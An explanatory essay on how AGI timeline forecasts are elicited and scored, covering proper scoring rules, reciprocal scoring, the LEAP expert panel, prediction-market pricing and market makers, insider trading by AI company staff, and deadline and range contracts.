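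A proper scoring rule removes this temptation, because forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and more negative the less probability they gave to the outcome.

| AGI arrives | Expert's belief | Score for reporting 20%, 50%, 30% | Score for claiming 10%, 80%, 10% |
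|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| 2035 to 2050 | 50% | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Later or never | 30% | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Expected score | | −1.03 | −1.26 |

The bottom row shows the expected score, which weights the score for each period by the expert's own belief that AGI will arrive then. Exaggerating improves the score if AGI arrives in the middle period but worsens the expected score, as does any other false report. If p is the expert's belief about each period and q is the reported probability, the expected loss from misreporting is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all periods, which is zero only when p and q match in every period.

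The logarithmic score takes no account of near misses. If AGI arrives in 2036, an expert who put most of their probability on 2035 does no better than one who put it on 2090, as long as both gave 2036 the same probability. The continuous ranked probability score does reward being close. It compares the forecaster's cumulative distribution, F(t), with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the date of the event, and adds up the squared gap over time:

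CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − S(t))² dt,

where S(t) is the step. Lower is better. Someone who was certain of 2045 when the event came in 2040 scores 5, the number of years by which they missed. Someone who spread their probability evenly from 2035 to 2045 scores about 0.8. This rule is also proper.

Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a user's curve gives to the date when the event happened. If the event falls beyond the range of the question, the score depends on the probability that the user placed there. The peer score subtracts the average of the other users' scores. A user whose density at the right date was twice the others' typical density gains ln 2, or about 0.69, before rescaling. Metaculus averages scores over the life of the question, which rewards people for forecasting early and keeping their forecasts up to date. People can also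 gain by copying the community forecast, which usually beats most individuals.

Whether a proper scoring rule encourages honesty depends on how the organiser turns scores into rewards. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters should be honest when their pay equals their score, but that most real forecasting contests rank people instead. If 100 people share the belief in the table and only the best score wins a prize, someone who claims 80% for the middle period has a 50% chance of beating everyone who was honest, while the honest forecasters can only tie with each other.

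### A score that arrives in decades

Even a proper scoring rule gives experts little reason to be careful if the score comes too late. In the table, exaggerating lowers the expert's score by 0.23 points. If an organiser pays $100 a point in 2050, that is a loss of $23 then, or about $7 today at 5% interest. This is little incentive to spend an afternoon refining a forecast, and the expert also has to trust that somebody will still be there to pay.

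Points on a website depend on the same trust. Metaculus once asked users whether it would still exist in 2030. It warned them that answering 99% would maximise their points whatever they believed, because they couldn't lose points if the site had shut down, but it asked them to answer in good faith anyway.

AGI could create a similar distortion. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040, but thinks that in half of those cases the world will have changed so much that nobody cares about the score. The score matters only in the 20% of cases where AGI arrives and people still care about it, and in the 60% where AGI doesn't arrive. The forecaster therefore maximizes their expected score by reporting 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%, so a proper rule would reward them for giving a later date than they believe. It's unclear how many forecasters think this way, and some surely care more about being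 right than about points. But for dates after about 2040, the incentive to be careful comes mostly from professional pride and from other people reading the forecast now.

### Rewarding a match with another panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into independent groups, and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered.

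Their argument for why this should produce honest forecasts starts from what a forecaster wants. Let θ be the true answer, f the forecast, f̄ the average of the other forecasts and C(e) the cost of an amount of effort e. The forecaster tries to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where α measures how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching. The best forecast is a weighted average of their estimate of the truth and their estimate of what others will say. If everyone's research gives an unbiased estimate of the truth, the best guess about other people's answers is one's own estimate, so the forecaster reports it. A bigger prize also makes more research worthwhile, even if nobody ever learns θ.

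But people could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. This lazy agreement fails if the others know that one of the three always does the research, which is why the method needs people with reputations to protect.

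The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. People were randomly assigned to three groups. Those in one group could win $100 for accuracy, those in another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and those in the control group only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group.

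Rewarding people for matching superforecasters' estimates improved their central estimates about as much as rewarding accuracy did. This result may not carry over to AGI timelines, because the superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy prizes on questions that resolved within weeks. With AGI, neither panel would have such a prize to keep its estimates tied to the outcome. On a second measure, which used all five percentiles that people gave, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. But that measure added up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, which rewards people for moving their percentiles closer together. The experiment therefore shows little about whether reciprocal scoring produces honest ranges, which are the main content of a timeline forecast.

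The main objection is that the method rewards conformity. An expert who thinks the whole field is wrong about AGI will lose money by saying so. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters should still use private information, because someone on a large team will probably find it too. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. This is reasonable for a fact in an untranslated article, but it doesn't help with confidential results inside an AI company or with an unusual judgement about facts that everyone already has.

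Their second study shows that good forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, when there were actually almost 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in 2021 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average.

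### How LEAP recruits, pays and questions its panel

LEAP is the most serious attempt so far to address both selection and incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run monthly surveys for at least three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to support it.

The institute drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated papers, leading economists, AI company staff, and researchers at policy organisations. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

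| Type of expert | On the list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

These shares are lower than the AI Impacts response rates, but participating in LEAP involves much more than answering one short questionnaire. With recommended experts and others added, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The number of experts participating fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by only 4% between the second and third.

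Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters receive half that, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. There are also prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and written rules for resolution. For uncertain quantities, panelists give 25%, 50% and 75% points, which they type in or drag on a chart. The scoring rule for these is proper too. At the 25% point, the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, so panelists do best by giving the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Topics have included energy use, mathematics benchmarks and, in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*,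 the effect of AI on AI research.

Some questions ask experts to predict the panel's own future opinions, and the answers are easy to misread. One asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could still answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to choose it. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, record this objection and the institute's decision to change the wording.

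LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds, whereas each AI Impacts round draws mostly new respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its original questions for the first time in the eighth survey, which also asked about AGI.

Prizes for accuracy work well for questions that resolve while the panel is running, but not for questions about AGI in 2050. The institute is considering reciprocal scoring and similar methods for questions it can't resolve in time, though none of the first three surveys used them. Some panelists also skip questions because they have inside information. They are right to do so out of duty to their employers, but the panel loses some of its best-informed answers, which no scoring rule can recover.

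## How does a prediction market produce a probability, and how easy is it for an expert to use?

Survey organisers have to choose how to combine the forecasts and how much weight to give each expert. In a prediction market, trading determines both. The price moves until nobody wants to buy or sell more at that level, and people who stake more money move it further.

### Why the price should be close to the probability

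If everyone agreed that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a contract paying $1 in that event should trade at about 30 cents, because at any other price people could expect to profit by buying or selling.

Traders can also buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive by then. One of the two has to pay, so if they cost 30 and 65 cents, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of collecting $1. Such trades keep the two prices adding up to about $1, but they don't make either price an accurate probability.

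People disagree about AGI, though, so the price depends on how much each of them stakes. In 2006, the economist Charles Manski modelled a market in which every trader puts all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price settles where it equals the share of the money held by people who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 30 cents, people with 30% of the money believe the probability is above 30%, and people with the other 70% believe it is lower.

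A price of 30 cents is therefore compatible with an average belief (weighted by money) anywhere between about 9% and 51%. The average is about 9% if the first group all think the probability is just over 30% and everyone else thinks it is zero (0.3 × 30%). It is about 51% if the first group are certain that AGI will arrive and everyone else thinks the probability is just under 30% (30% + 0.7 × 30%).

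The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that few people bet everything they have. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, who stake more when they disagree more with the price but never risk losing everything. With such traders, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth.

If ten traders have $1,000 each, and nine think the probability is 20% while one thinks it is 80%, their average belief is 26%. The price is also 26 cents in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, but 20 cents in Manski's. If the optimist has $9,000 instead, the price is 50 cents in both models, although nobody has changed their mind. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumption about behaviour is more realistic, so a price is usually a reasonable guide to the average belief weighted by each trader's money, but richer traders don't necessarily know more about AI.

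Some people also trade for reasons other than profit. A programmer who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 might still pay 25 cents for the contract, as insurance against losing their job. If enough programmers did this, the price could stay above the probability that any of them would give.

### The order book on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, which is a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. For the 2030 contract, it might look like this:

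| Price | Contracts people want to buy | Contracts people want to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | – | 500 |
| 35 cents | – | 200 |
| 32 cents | – | 100 |
| 28 cents | 150 | – |
| 25 cents | 300 | – |

According to Asterisk, people usually take the market's probability to be the midpoint between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers will accept. If those prices are 28 and 32 cents, the probability is 30%.

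Now someone buys 300 contracts. They pay $32 for the first 100 and $70 for the next 200. The cheapest contract left costs 40 cents, so the midpoint rises to 34%. A trade of $102 has moved the published probability by four percentage points, so this market has little liquidity.

The midpoint is also much less informative when the best offers to buy and sell are far apart. For example, it would still be 30% if the best buyer offered 10 cents and the cheapest seller wanted 50.

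A trader who doesn't want to pay 32 cents can post an offer to buy at 30, but the offer may never be accepted. Some traders make money by posting offers to both buy and sell and earning the difference between the two prices. They lose money whenever they trade with someone who knows more than they do, so they have little reason to post offers on a contract that few other people trade.

### Hanson's automated market maker

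Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a market that uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that this suits markets with few participants who don't trade every day, because nobody has to wait for someone else to take the other side of a trade. Ford, Google, General Electric, Chevron, and the British and Czech governments have all used markets of this type.

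The program keeps a running total, C, that depends on how many contracts it has sold on each outcome:

C = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)),

where q₁ is the number sold on the first outcome, n is the number of outcomes and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The current price of the first outcome is

p₁ = exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)),

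and the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose the operator opens a yes-or-no market with b = 100. Nobody has bought anything, so both prices are 50 cents and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. An expert who thinks the probability is 80% values each "yes" contract at 80 cents, so they should keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents. That happens after 138.6 contracts, because exp(1.386) is 4 and 4 / (4 + 1) is 80%. C is now 100 ln 5, or 160.9, so the expert has paid $91.60, an average of 66 cents per contract. If the event happens, the contracts pay $138.60 and the expert gains $47. If it doesn't, the expert loses the $91.60.

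These amounts come from the logarithmic score. Raising the probability from 50% to 80% improves that score by ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the event happens, and worsens it by 0.916 if it doesn't. Multiplying these changes by b gives the gain of $47 and the loss of $91.60. As Galanis and Mikhalishchev explain, each trader in this type of market earns the difference between their own score and the score of the forecast they replaced. The expert therefore has the same reason to be honest as under any proper scoring rule, if they can afford the trade and don't mind the risk. An expert with only $50 would have to stop at about 70%, and anyone reading the price would underestimate how likely they think the event is.

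The operator pays for the improvement between the first forecast and the last, however many trades come in between. In the example, the program collected $91.60 and paid out $138.60, so the operator lost $47. If a second trader had pushed the price back down to 60% before the event happened, that trader would have lost $28.80, and the operator's total loss would have been $18.20.

The most an operator can lose is b ln n, assuming the market opens with equal prices. With two outcomes and b = 100 that is $69.30, and with ten outcomes it is $230.30. A larger b makes the market more liquid, but it also makes the subsidy larger:

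| b | Cost of moving the price from 50% to 80% | Trader's gain if right | Operator's greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $91.60 | $47 | $69.30 |
| 1,000 | $916 | $470 | $693 |
| 10,000 | $9,163 | $4,700 | $6,931 |

With b = 100, anyone with $92 can move the forecast from 50% to 80%, and an expert who knows better can't earn much by moving it back. With b = 10,000, the same change costs over $9,000, and correcting it pays enough to justify an afternoon's work. The $6,931 subsidy is cheap for a foundation that wants a forecast. It is much less than LEAP's grant of over $1 million, though LEAP asks many questions and also collects reasons. An order book doesn't require anyone to provide this subsidy, and unpopular questions may not get one.

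### Play money on Manifold

Manifold also uses an automated market maker, with a different formula, and its users trade in a play currency called mana. Any user can write a question there. Asterisk notes that the real-money sites don't allow this, so Manifold is the easiest place to find a market on an obscure AI milestone.

People may be careless with play money, but traders with a lot of mana, Manifold's play money, have often earned it by forecasting well. Traders on Kalshi, which uses real money, may be rich for other reasons, such as an inheritance. If prices reflect wealth, it helps if the wealthy traders are good forecasters.

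In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared play-money and real-money market prices for American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for play-money markets, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI in 2040, because football games resolve within a week and fans enjoy studying them.

More recent data haven't settled the matter. An analysis in Asterisk covered thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, but too few of their questions overlapped with those on Manifold and Metaculus for a good comparison. On AI, for example, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after. An announcement by OpenAI within a year is a different event from the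 arrival of AGI before 2036, so we can't tell from these numbers whether real money made anyone more careful.

### What an AI researcher has to do

Suppose a university researcher thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, sees the contract trading at about 30 cents, and wants the market's forecast to reflect their own estimate.

The researcher first needs an account. Kalshi collects personal information to verify each account holder's identity. Polymarket's global exchange runs on cryptocurrency and tries to block Americans, though Blockworks, a cryptocurrency publication, describes the block as weak. The researcher then has to deposit money, which may mean setting up a cryptocurrency wallet.

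Next they have to decide how much to stake. A standard guide is the Kelly criterion, which gives the fraction of their budget that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

(belief − price) / (1 − price).

With a belief of 45% and a price of 30 cents, the formula gives 0.15 / 0.70, or 21%, so a researcher with $1,000 set aside for trading should spend $214. With a belief of 35%, it gives 7%, or $71. Many experts couldn't tell you whether they mean 35% or 45%, a difference that hardly matters in a survey but triples the bet here.

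Experts may also be unable to place the bet they want. The formula gives a bet of 714 contracts at 30 cents, but the order book above has none at that price and only 300 for less than 40 cents. Kalshi's rulebook also includes position limits, though these are more likely to affect a hedge fund than an academic.

After that, the researcher has to keep watching the market. If the price falls to 20 cents, either the contract has become a bargain or other people have learned something, and the researcher has to work out which. If the researcher's own belief falls to 25%, they should sell. An unfilled offer needs even closer watching, because a faster trader can accept it minutes after bad news, before the researcher has read the news. The money may also be tied up for years.

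None of this is difficult for someone who likes trading, but most AI researchers have never traded, and trading requires skills that have nothing to do with AI. On Metaculus, the researcher would just move a slider to 45%. LEAP pays its experts to complete a whole survey, which takes about 44 minutes. The researcher could easily spend longer than that on a single Kalshi question, with their own money at risk.

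### What the price leaves out

If our researcher buys the 300 contracts, everyone else sees the midpoint rise from 30% to 34%. They don't learn that the buyer studies AI, that the buyer believes the probability is 45%, or why the buyer believes this.

The biggest drawback of prediction markets for AI timelines is probably that the price doesn't show traders' reasons. Readers of the LessWrong thread could argue with each step of Ethan Perez's forecast. Traders can explain their reasoning in comments, but a trader with a good argument often makes more money by keeping quiet until they have finished buying.

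The price also doesn't show how much traders disagree. A contract on AGI by 2030 could trade at 30 cents because everyone thinks the probability is 30%, or because traders with 30% of the money are certain it will happen and the rest think it impossible. A government should respond differently in the second case, since it suggests that some traders are badly wrong and that it would be worth finding out which ones.

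It is hard to know who the traders are or how many there are. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what a particular wallet buys, but not the owner's name or job. Asterisk suggests that some markets with a lot of trading have only a handful of traders, each betting thousands of dollars.

### Trading by staff at AI companies

The people who know most about AI progress often work for the companies that produce it, and several sets of rules restrict their trading.

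US law restricts insider trading less in prediction markets than in company shares. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that company insiders who trade their own firm's shares violate a duty to its shareholders. Event contracts have no shareholders, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, relies on a narrower theory, under which it must show that the trader misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal court accepted this theory in October 2026, in a case about a soldier and a secret military operation. The court left for trial whether the contracts were "swaps", the category the law covers.

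On this reading, an OpenAI researcher who trades on a general hunch that progress will be fast, without using secrets, is probably within the law. Kalshi's stricter rules bar anyone who "has access or is in a position to access" important non-public information, whether or not they use it, and anyone with any influence over the event. Read literally, these rules could exclude much of a leading laboratory's technical staff from trading a contract on when AGI will arrive.

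Kalshi has also started to enforce this before trades are made. Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Moves to Screen Potential Insiders Before Trades Are Placed* reports that the company will ask traders for employment details in markets it considers vulnerable. Its example was a contract on whether OpenAI or Anthropic goes public first.

Some employers have their own policies on prediction markets or are adopting them. Semafor asked more than 100 companies and other firms, and few had explicit rules (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception, having recently told staff not to use confidential information to bet on prediction markets and fired somebody for doing so.

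Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report on the firing. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Wired also cited the financial data company Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023, including product launches and Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In December 2025, according to The Information, four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th.

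Luck is a hard way to explain 13 new wallets in two days. Some of these people may still have been lucky, since anyone who searches for new accounts with big wins will find a few innocent ones.

The best-documented case against an employee of an AI company concerns bets on Google's list of the year's most searched people, not on AI. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, used internal data to place the bets. It says he risked about $2.75 million in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that the trading took place outside the United States. By early October 2026 the CFTC had brought four cases over prediction markets, none about a contract on AI progress.

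All the suspicious AI trades were about events days or weeks away, such as the release date of a product that an employee had already seen. Nobody at OpenAI has similar inside knowledge of when AGI will arrive. Excluding laboratory staff from a contract that runs to 2040 is still a real loss, because they have good judgement and early access to new models. The loss is greater for a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI this year, because the people who would make that decision can't trade on it.

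Surveys have a milder version of this problem. LEAP's panelists sometimes skip questions because of what they know, but their employers are more likely to let them give an anonymous opinion than make a profitable bet.

### Are a few informed traders enough?

Supporters of markets reasonably argue that it doesn't matter if most experts never trade, or if most traders are ignorant, because a few well-informed people with enough money can correct the price and will profit from doing so. In the example with b = 100, one person moved the forecast from 50% to 80%.

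Robert Forsythe and colleagues studied a small market on the 1988 US presidential election. Many traders were biased towards their preferred candidate, but the price was still accurate, apparently because a minority of less biased traders set it.

The price corrects faster when informed traders compete. Someone who alone knows the answer does best to buy slowly, since a sudden price jump would reveal it to everyone else. When several people have the same information, they race to profit before their rivals and the price adjusts fast, according to *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026), a review by the consultancy Cornerstone Research. The review also says that each trade moves the price less when there is more uninformed trading.

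The Google case shows how wrong a price can be even while an informed person is trading. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2026), Spagnuolo bet that the musician d4vd would be the most searched person of the year even when the probability on Polymarket was near zero. If the allegations are true, he had seen the list and was betting heavily at a time when anyone who trusted the price would have been confident in the wrong outcome.

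A market can fail to combine what its traders know when no single trader knows the answer. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI and Google release their next models in the same month. Each will release in June or July, with equal probability. One trader knows OpenAI's month and another knows Google's. Together they know the answer, but each alone still thinks the probability is 50%. If the price is 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade, and the price stays there.

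Cheap research can fix this, because either trader might pay to find out the other company's plans. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if information is cheap enough, the price converges to the right value for any contract that pays a different amount in every possible state of the world. But yes-or-no contracts pay the same amount in many different states. They show that for most of these contracts, under some combinations of beliefs and private information, the price can still get stuck at the wrong value unless acquiring more information is free.

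Their model also assumes that the traders' combined information reveals the answer. That is reasonable for a product launch, and it was true of Google's search data, but it isn't true of AGI, because AI researchers still wouldn't know the year if they all pooled everything they knew. There is therefore no informed minority of the kind the reply requires. Some people may have better judgement, and a market can give them more influence if they have made money on earlier forecasts. But to profit from that judgement on a contract about 2040, they have to wait until the event happens or other traders come to agree with them.

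## How well can yes-or-no contracts express a belief about a date?

Someone trading a yes-or-no contract can only push one price up or down. This is enough for an election, but a belief about when AGI will arrive covers every future year, plus the chance that it never comes.

### What one contract leaves out

Suppose two AI researchers, Ana and Tom, hold these views in late 2026:

| | Before 2028 | In 2028 or 2029 | In the 2030s | In 2040 or later, or never |
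|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 28% | 60% | 10% |
| Tom | 25% | 5% | 5% | 65% |

Two forecasters, Ana and Tom, might both value a contract on "AGI before 2030" at 30 cents. At that price neither would trade, and nobody would learn that they disagree. Ana's median date for AGI is spring 2033. Tom thinks current methods will either succeed very soon or fail, so he gives AGI only a 35% chance of arriving before 2040. If they advised a government, Tom would want it to prepare for next year, while Ana could recommend a programme that takes five years to set up.

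Price changes are just as ambiguous. If the contract rises from 30 to 40 cents, traders may now expect AGI a few years earlier, or they may have become more confident that it will arrive at all. A second contract with a deadline of 2040 would help distinguish these explanations, because Ana values it at 90 cents and Tom at 35.

### Building a distribution from a deadline series

Manifold's early-2025 prices of 14% before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029 divide the future into four periods:

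| Period | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 14% |
| 2026 or 2027 | 47 − 14 | 33% |
| 2028 | 57 − 47 | 10% |
| 2029 or later, or never | 100 − 57 | 43% |

The cumulative probability is 47% at the start of 2028, three points short of the 50% that marks the median. If the 10 points for 2028 are spread evenly over the year, it reaches 50% three tenths of the way through, in the second half of April. An error of one point in the "before 2028" price would move the median by three or four weeks, so the estimate should be no more precise than "spring 2028".

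Traders thought that AGI, if it hadn't arrived yet, was about as likely to arrive in 2028 as in either of the two years before. The table gives 2028 a lower probability mostly because there is only a 53% chance that AGI is still to come by then, not because traders expected progress to slow. The 10% for 2028 is 19% of that 53%, and the equivalent figure for 2026 and 2027 is about 21% a year.

These prices don't show whether the 43% in the last row belongs mostly to 2029 or mostly to "never", so a reader can't work out the later quartile or an average date. Adding later deadlines solves most of this problem. By April 2025, the series listed on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?* extended to "before 2048", which stood at 90%. The median of that distribution was in late November 2028, and the middle half ran from mid-2027 to mid-2035. Only 10% of the probability was not assigned to any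 period before 2048.

A deadline series is easier to read than to trade on. A trader who wants to bet that AGI will arrive in 2028 has to buy Yes on "before 2029" for 57 cents and No on "before 2028" for 53 cents. The pair costs $1.10 and pays $2 if AGI arrives in 2028 and $1 otherwise. This amounts to a 10-cent bet with a $1 prize, but it ties up 11 times as much money as it puts at risk.

### When the deadlines contradict each other

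AGI can't arrive before 2028 without also arriving before 2029, so the later contract should never be cheaper. But each contract in a series is usually a separate market, and buying one doesn't move the price of the next. Suppose "before 2028" costs 47 cents and "before 2029" falls to 45. Buying No on the first and Yes on the second then costs 53 + 45, or 98 cents, and pays at least a dollar whenever AGI arrives.

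| AGI arrives | No on "before 2028" pays | Yes on "before 2029" pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| In 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader gains at least two cents whatever happens. In theory, trades like this, called arbitrage, keep prices consistent. But someone who bought the pair in early 2025 might have to wait until the start of 2028 for the dollar, so the guaranteed return is 2% over three years before fees, less than a savings account would pay. A trader who gives AGI a good chance of arriving in 2028 might want the pair for the $2 payout, but that is a bet on AGI that only people with that view will make.

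Contradictory probabilities can therefore persist. In April 2025, Manifold's markets put the chance of AGI at 79% before 2038 but 78% before 2039. Its series on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had a larger contradiction, with 23% before 2029 but 16% before 2030.

Real-money markets can also give a later deadline lower odds than an earlier one. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) lists Kalshi's odds on 28 March 2026 as 51% for an announcement before April 2028 and 48% for one before July 2028. A trader who could deal at exactly those prices would make three cents on 97 after two years. Probably nobody could, because the best offers to buy and sell are often several cents apart, enough to wipe out the profit.

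A series can also be misleading when it contains no outright contradiction. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* has prices for the same series from a few days earlier in April 2025. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives the implied probability that AGI arrives in each year:

| AGI arrives in | Earlier prices | A few days later |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 16% |
| 2028 | 25% | 18% |
| 2029 | 8% | 13% |
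| 2030 | 3% | 1% |
| 2031 | 3% | 3% |
| 2032 | 5% | 0% |

Nobody believes that AGI could arrive in 2031 or 2033 but not in 2032. The implied probability for 2032 fell to zero because the price of "before 2032" rose from 64% to 69% while "before 2033" stayed at 69%. If each of two prices is wrong by two points, the difference between them can be wrong by four, which is more than the probability either set of prices implied for 2030 or 2031. Reading a deadline series in blocks of several years is safer, as is fitting a smooth curve to it, which survey organisers do with experts' answers.

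### Date ranges

An operator can avoid the awkward pair of trades by offering contracts on ranges that don't overlap, such as one for each year. These ranges resemble the bins that experts fill in. The bet on 2028 then costs about 10 cents instead of $1.10. The last range should cover everything later, including never, so that exactly one contract pays.

The main drawback is that the ranges divide the trading between them. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows the problem well, though it is about a valuation and not a date. It opened in August 2026, and that autumn its eight ranges had attracted $319,365 of trading. In the table, the selling price is $1 minus the price of a No contract, because buying No amounts to selling Yes.

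| Valuation | Trading so far | Price to buy Yes | Price to sell Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | $12,323 | 2.4¢ | 0.6¢ |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | $19,467 | 7.8¢ | 5.1¢ |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | $67,976 | 68.3¢ | 62.7¢ |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | $127,216 | 21.0¢ | 15.0¢ |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | $52,326 | 11.1¢ | 3.2¢ |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | $17,232 | 0.6¢ | 0.3¢ |
| $2.50 trillion or more | $12,378 | 0.3¢ | 0.2¢ |
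| No listing by the end of 2027 | $10,447 | 2.5¢ | 0.7¢ |

Two ranges had 61% of the trading, and four had less than $18,000 each. Someone who bought Yes on every range would pay $1.14 for a certain $1, and someone who sold Yes on every range would collect 88 cents and owe $1. Neither trade is profitable, so arbitrage doesn't push the buying and selling prices closer together. The published probability of 7% for the $2.00–2.25 trillion range is the midpoint of a wide gap between those prices, and a trader who thinks the chance is 5% or 10% has no profitable trade to make.

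And this market was about a listing that traders thought almost certain to happen by the end of 2027. Smaller markets have much less trading to divide among their contracts. *Distribution Markets*, a proposal on a personal website for a different kind of market, cites a Polymarket question on the price of a cryptocurrency, where $11,234 of trading was spread over 11 ranges.

Trading isn't spread evenly across contracts with different thresholds. *Hedging That Needs Continuous Probability*, a blog post about contracts at a series of price levels, reports $15.7 million of trading at the $100 level and $3.1 million at $95. It attributes the difference partly to a preference for round numbers. For the same reason, AGI deadlines of 2030 and 2050 would probably attract many more traders than 2037, which would get almost none.

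Play money doesn't help if few people trade. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* offered 13 answers and attracted six traders. Every year from 2028 to 2035 was priced between 7% and 10%. Those prices might reflect what the six traders believed, or they might just be close to the software's starting prices.

### Contracts that pay in proportion to the date

A single contract can cover all dates if its payment depends on how long AGI takes. The blog post *Ordered Prediction Markets* illustrates this with a bet on car production. Alice expects Tesla to produce 500,000 cars and Bob expects 400,000, so Alice pays Bob 45 cents and Bob promises her $1 for every million produced. Someone has to hold Bob's money until the bet is settled, so the payment needs an upper limit.

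For AGI, the contract could pay one cent for each New Year's Day from 2026 to 2048 on which AGI has not yet arrived. This is the same as owning a one-cent No contract on every deadline in Manifold's series, so the fair price is the sum of those No prices. In April 2025 the sum was about seven cents, which implies an expected year of 2032.

The median from the same prices was in 2028. The expected year is later because it is an average, which the long right tail pulls up by an amount that depends on the payment limit. Here the 10% chance of no AGI before 2048 counts as "2048". If the limit were 2100 and that whole 10% meant "never", the expected year would be 2037, even if no trader had changed their mind.

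An average can also be a year that nobody expects. If half of the traders expect AGI in 2029 and half in 2069, a proportional contract gives 2049. *The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) gives the example of an inflation market where traders are split between a very low estimate and a very high one. The price settles in the middle, and a policy designed around it would suit neither case.

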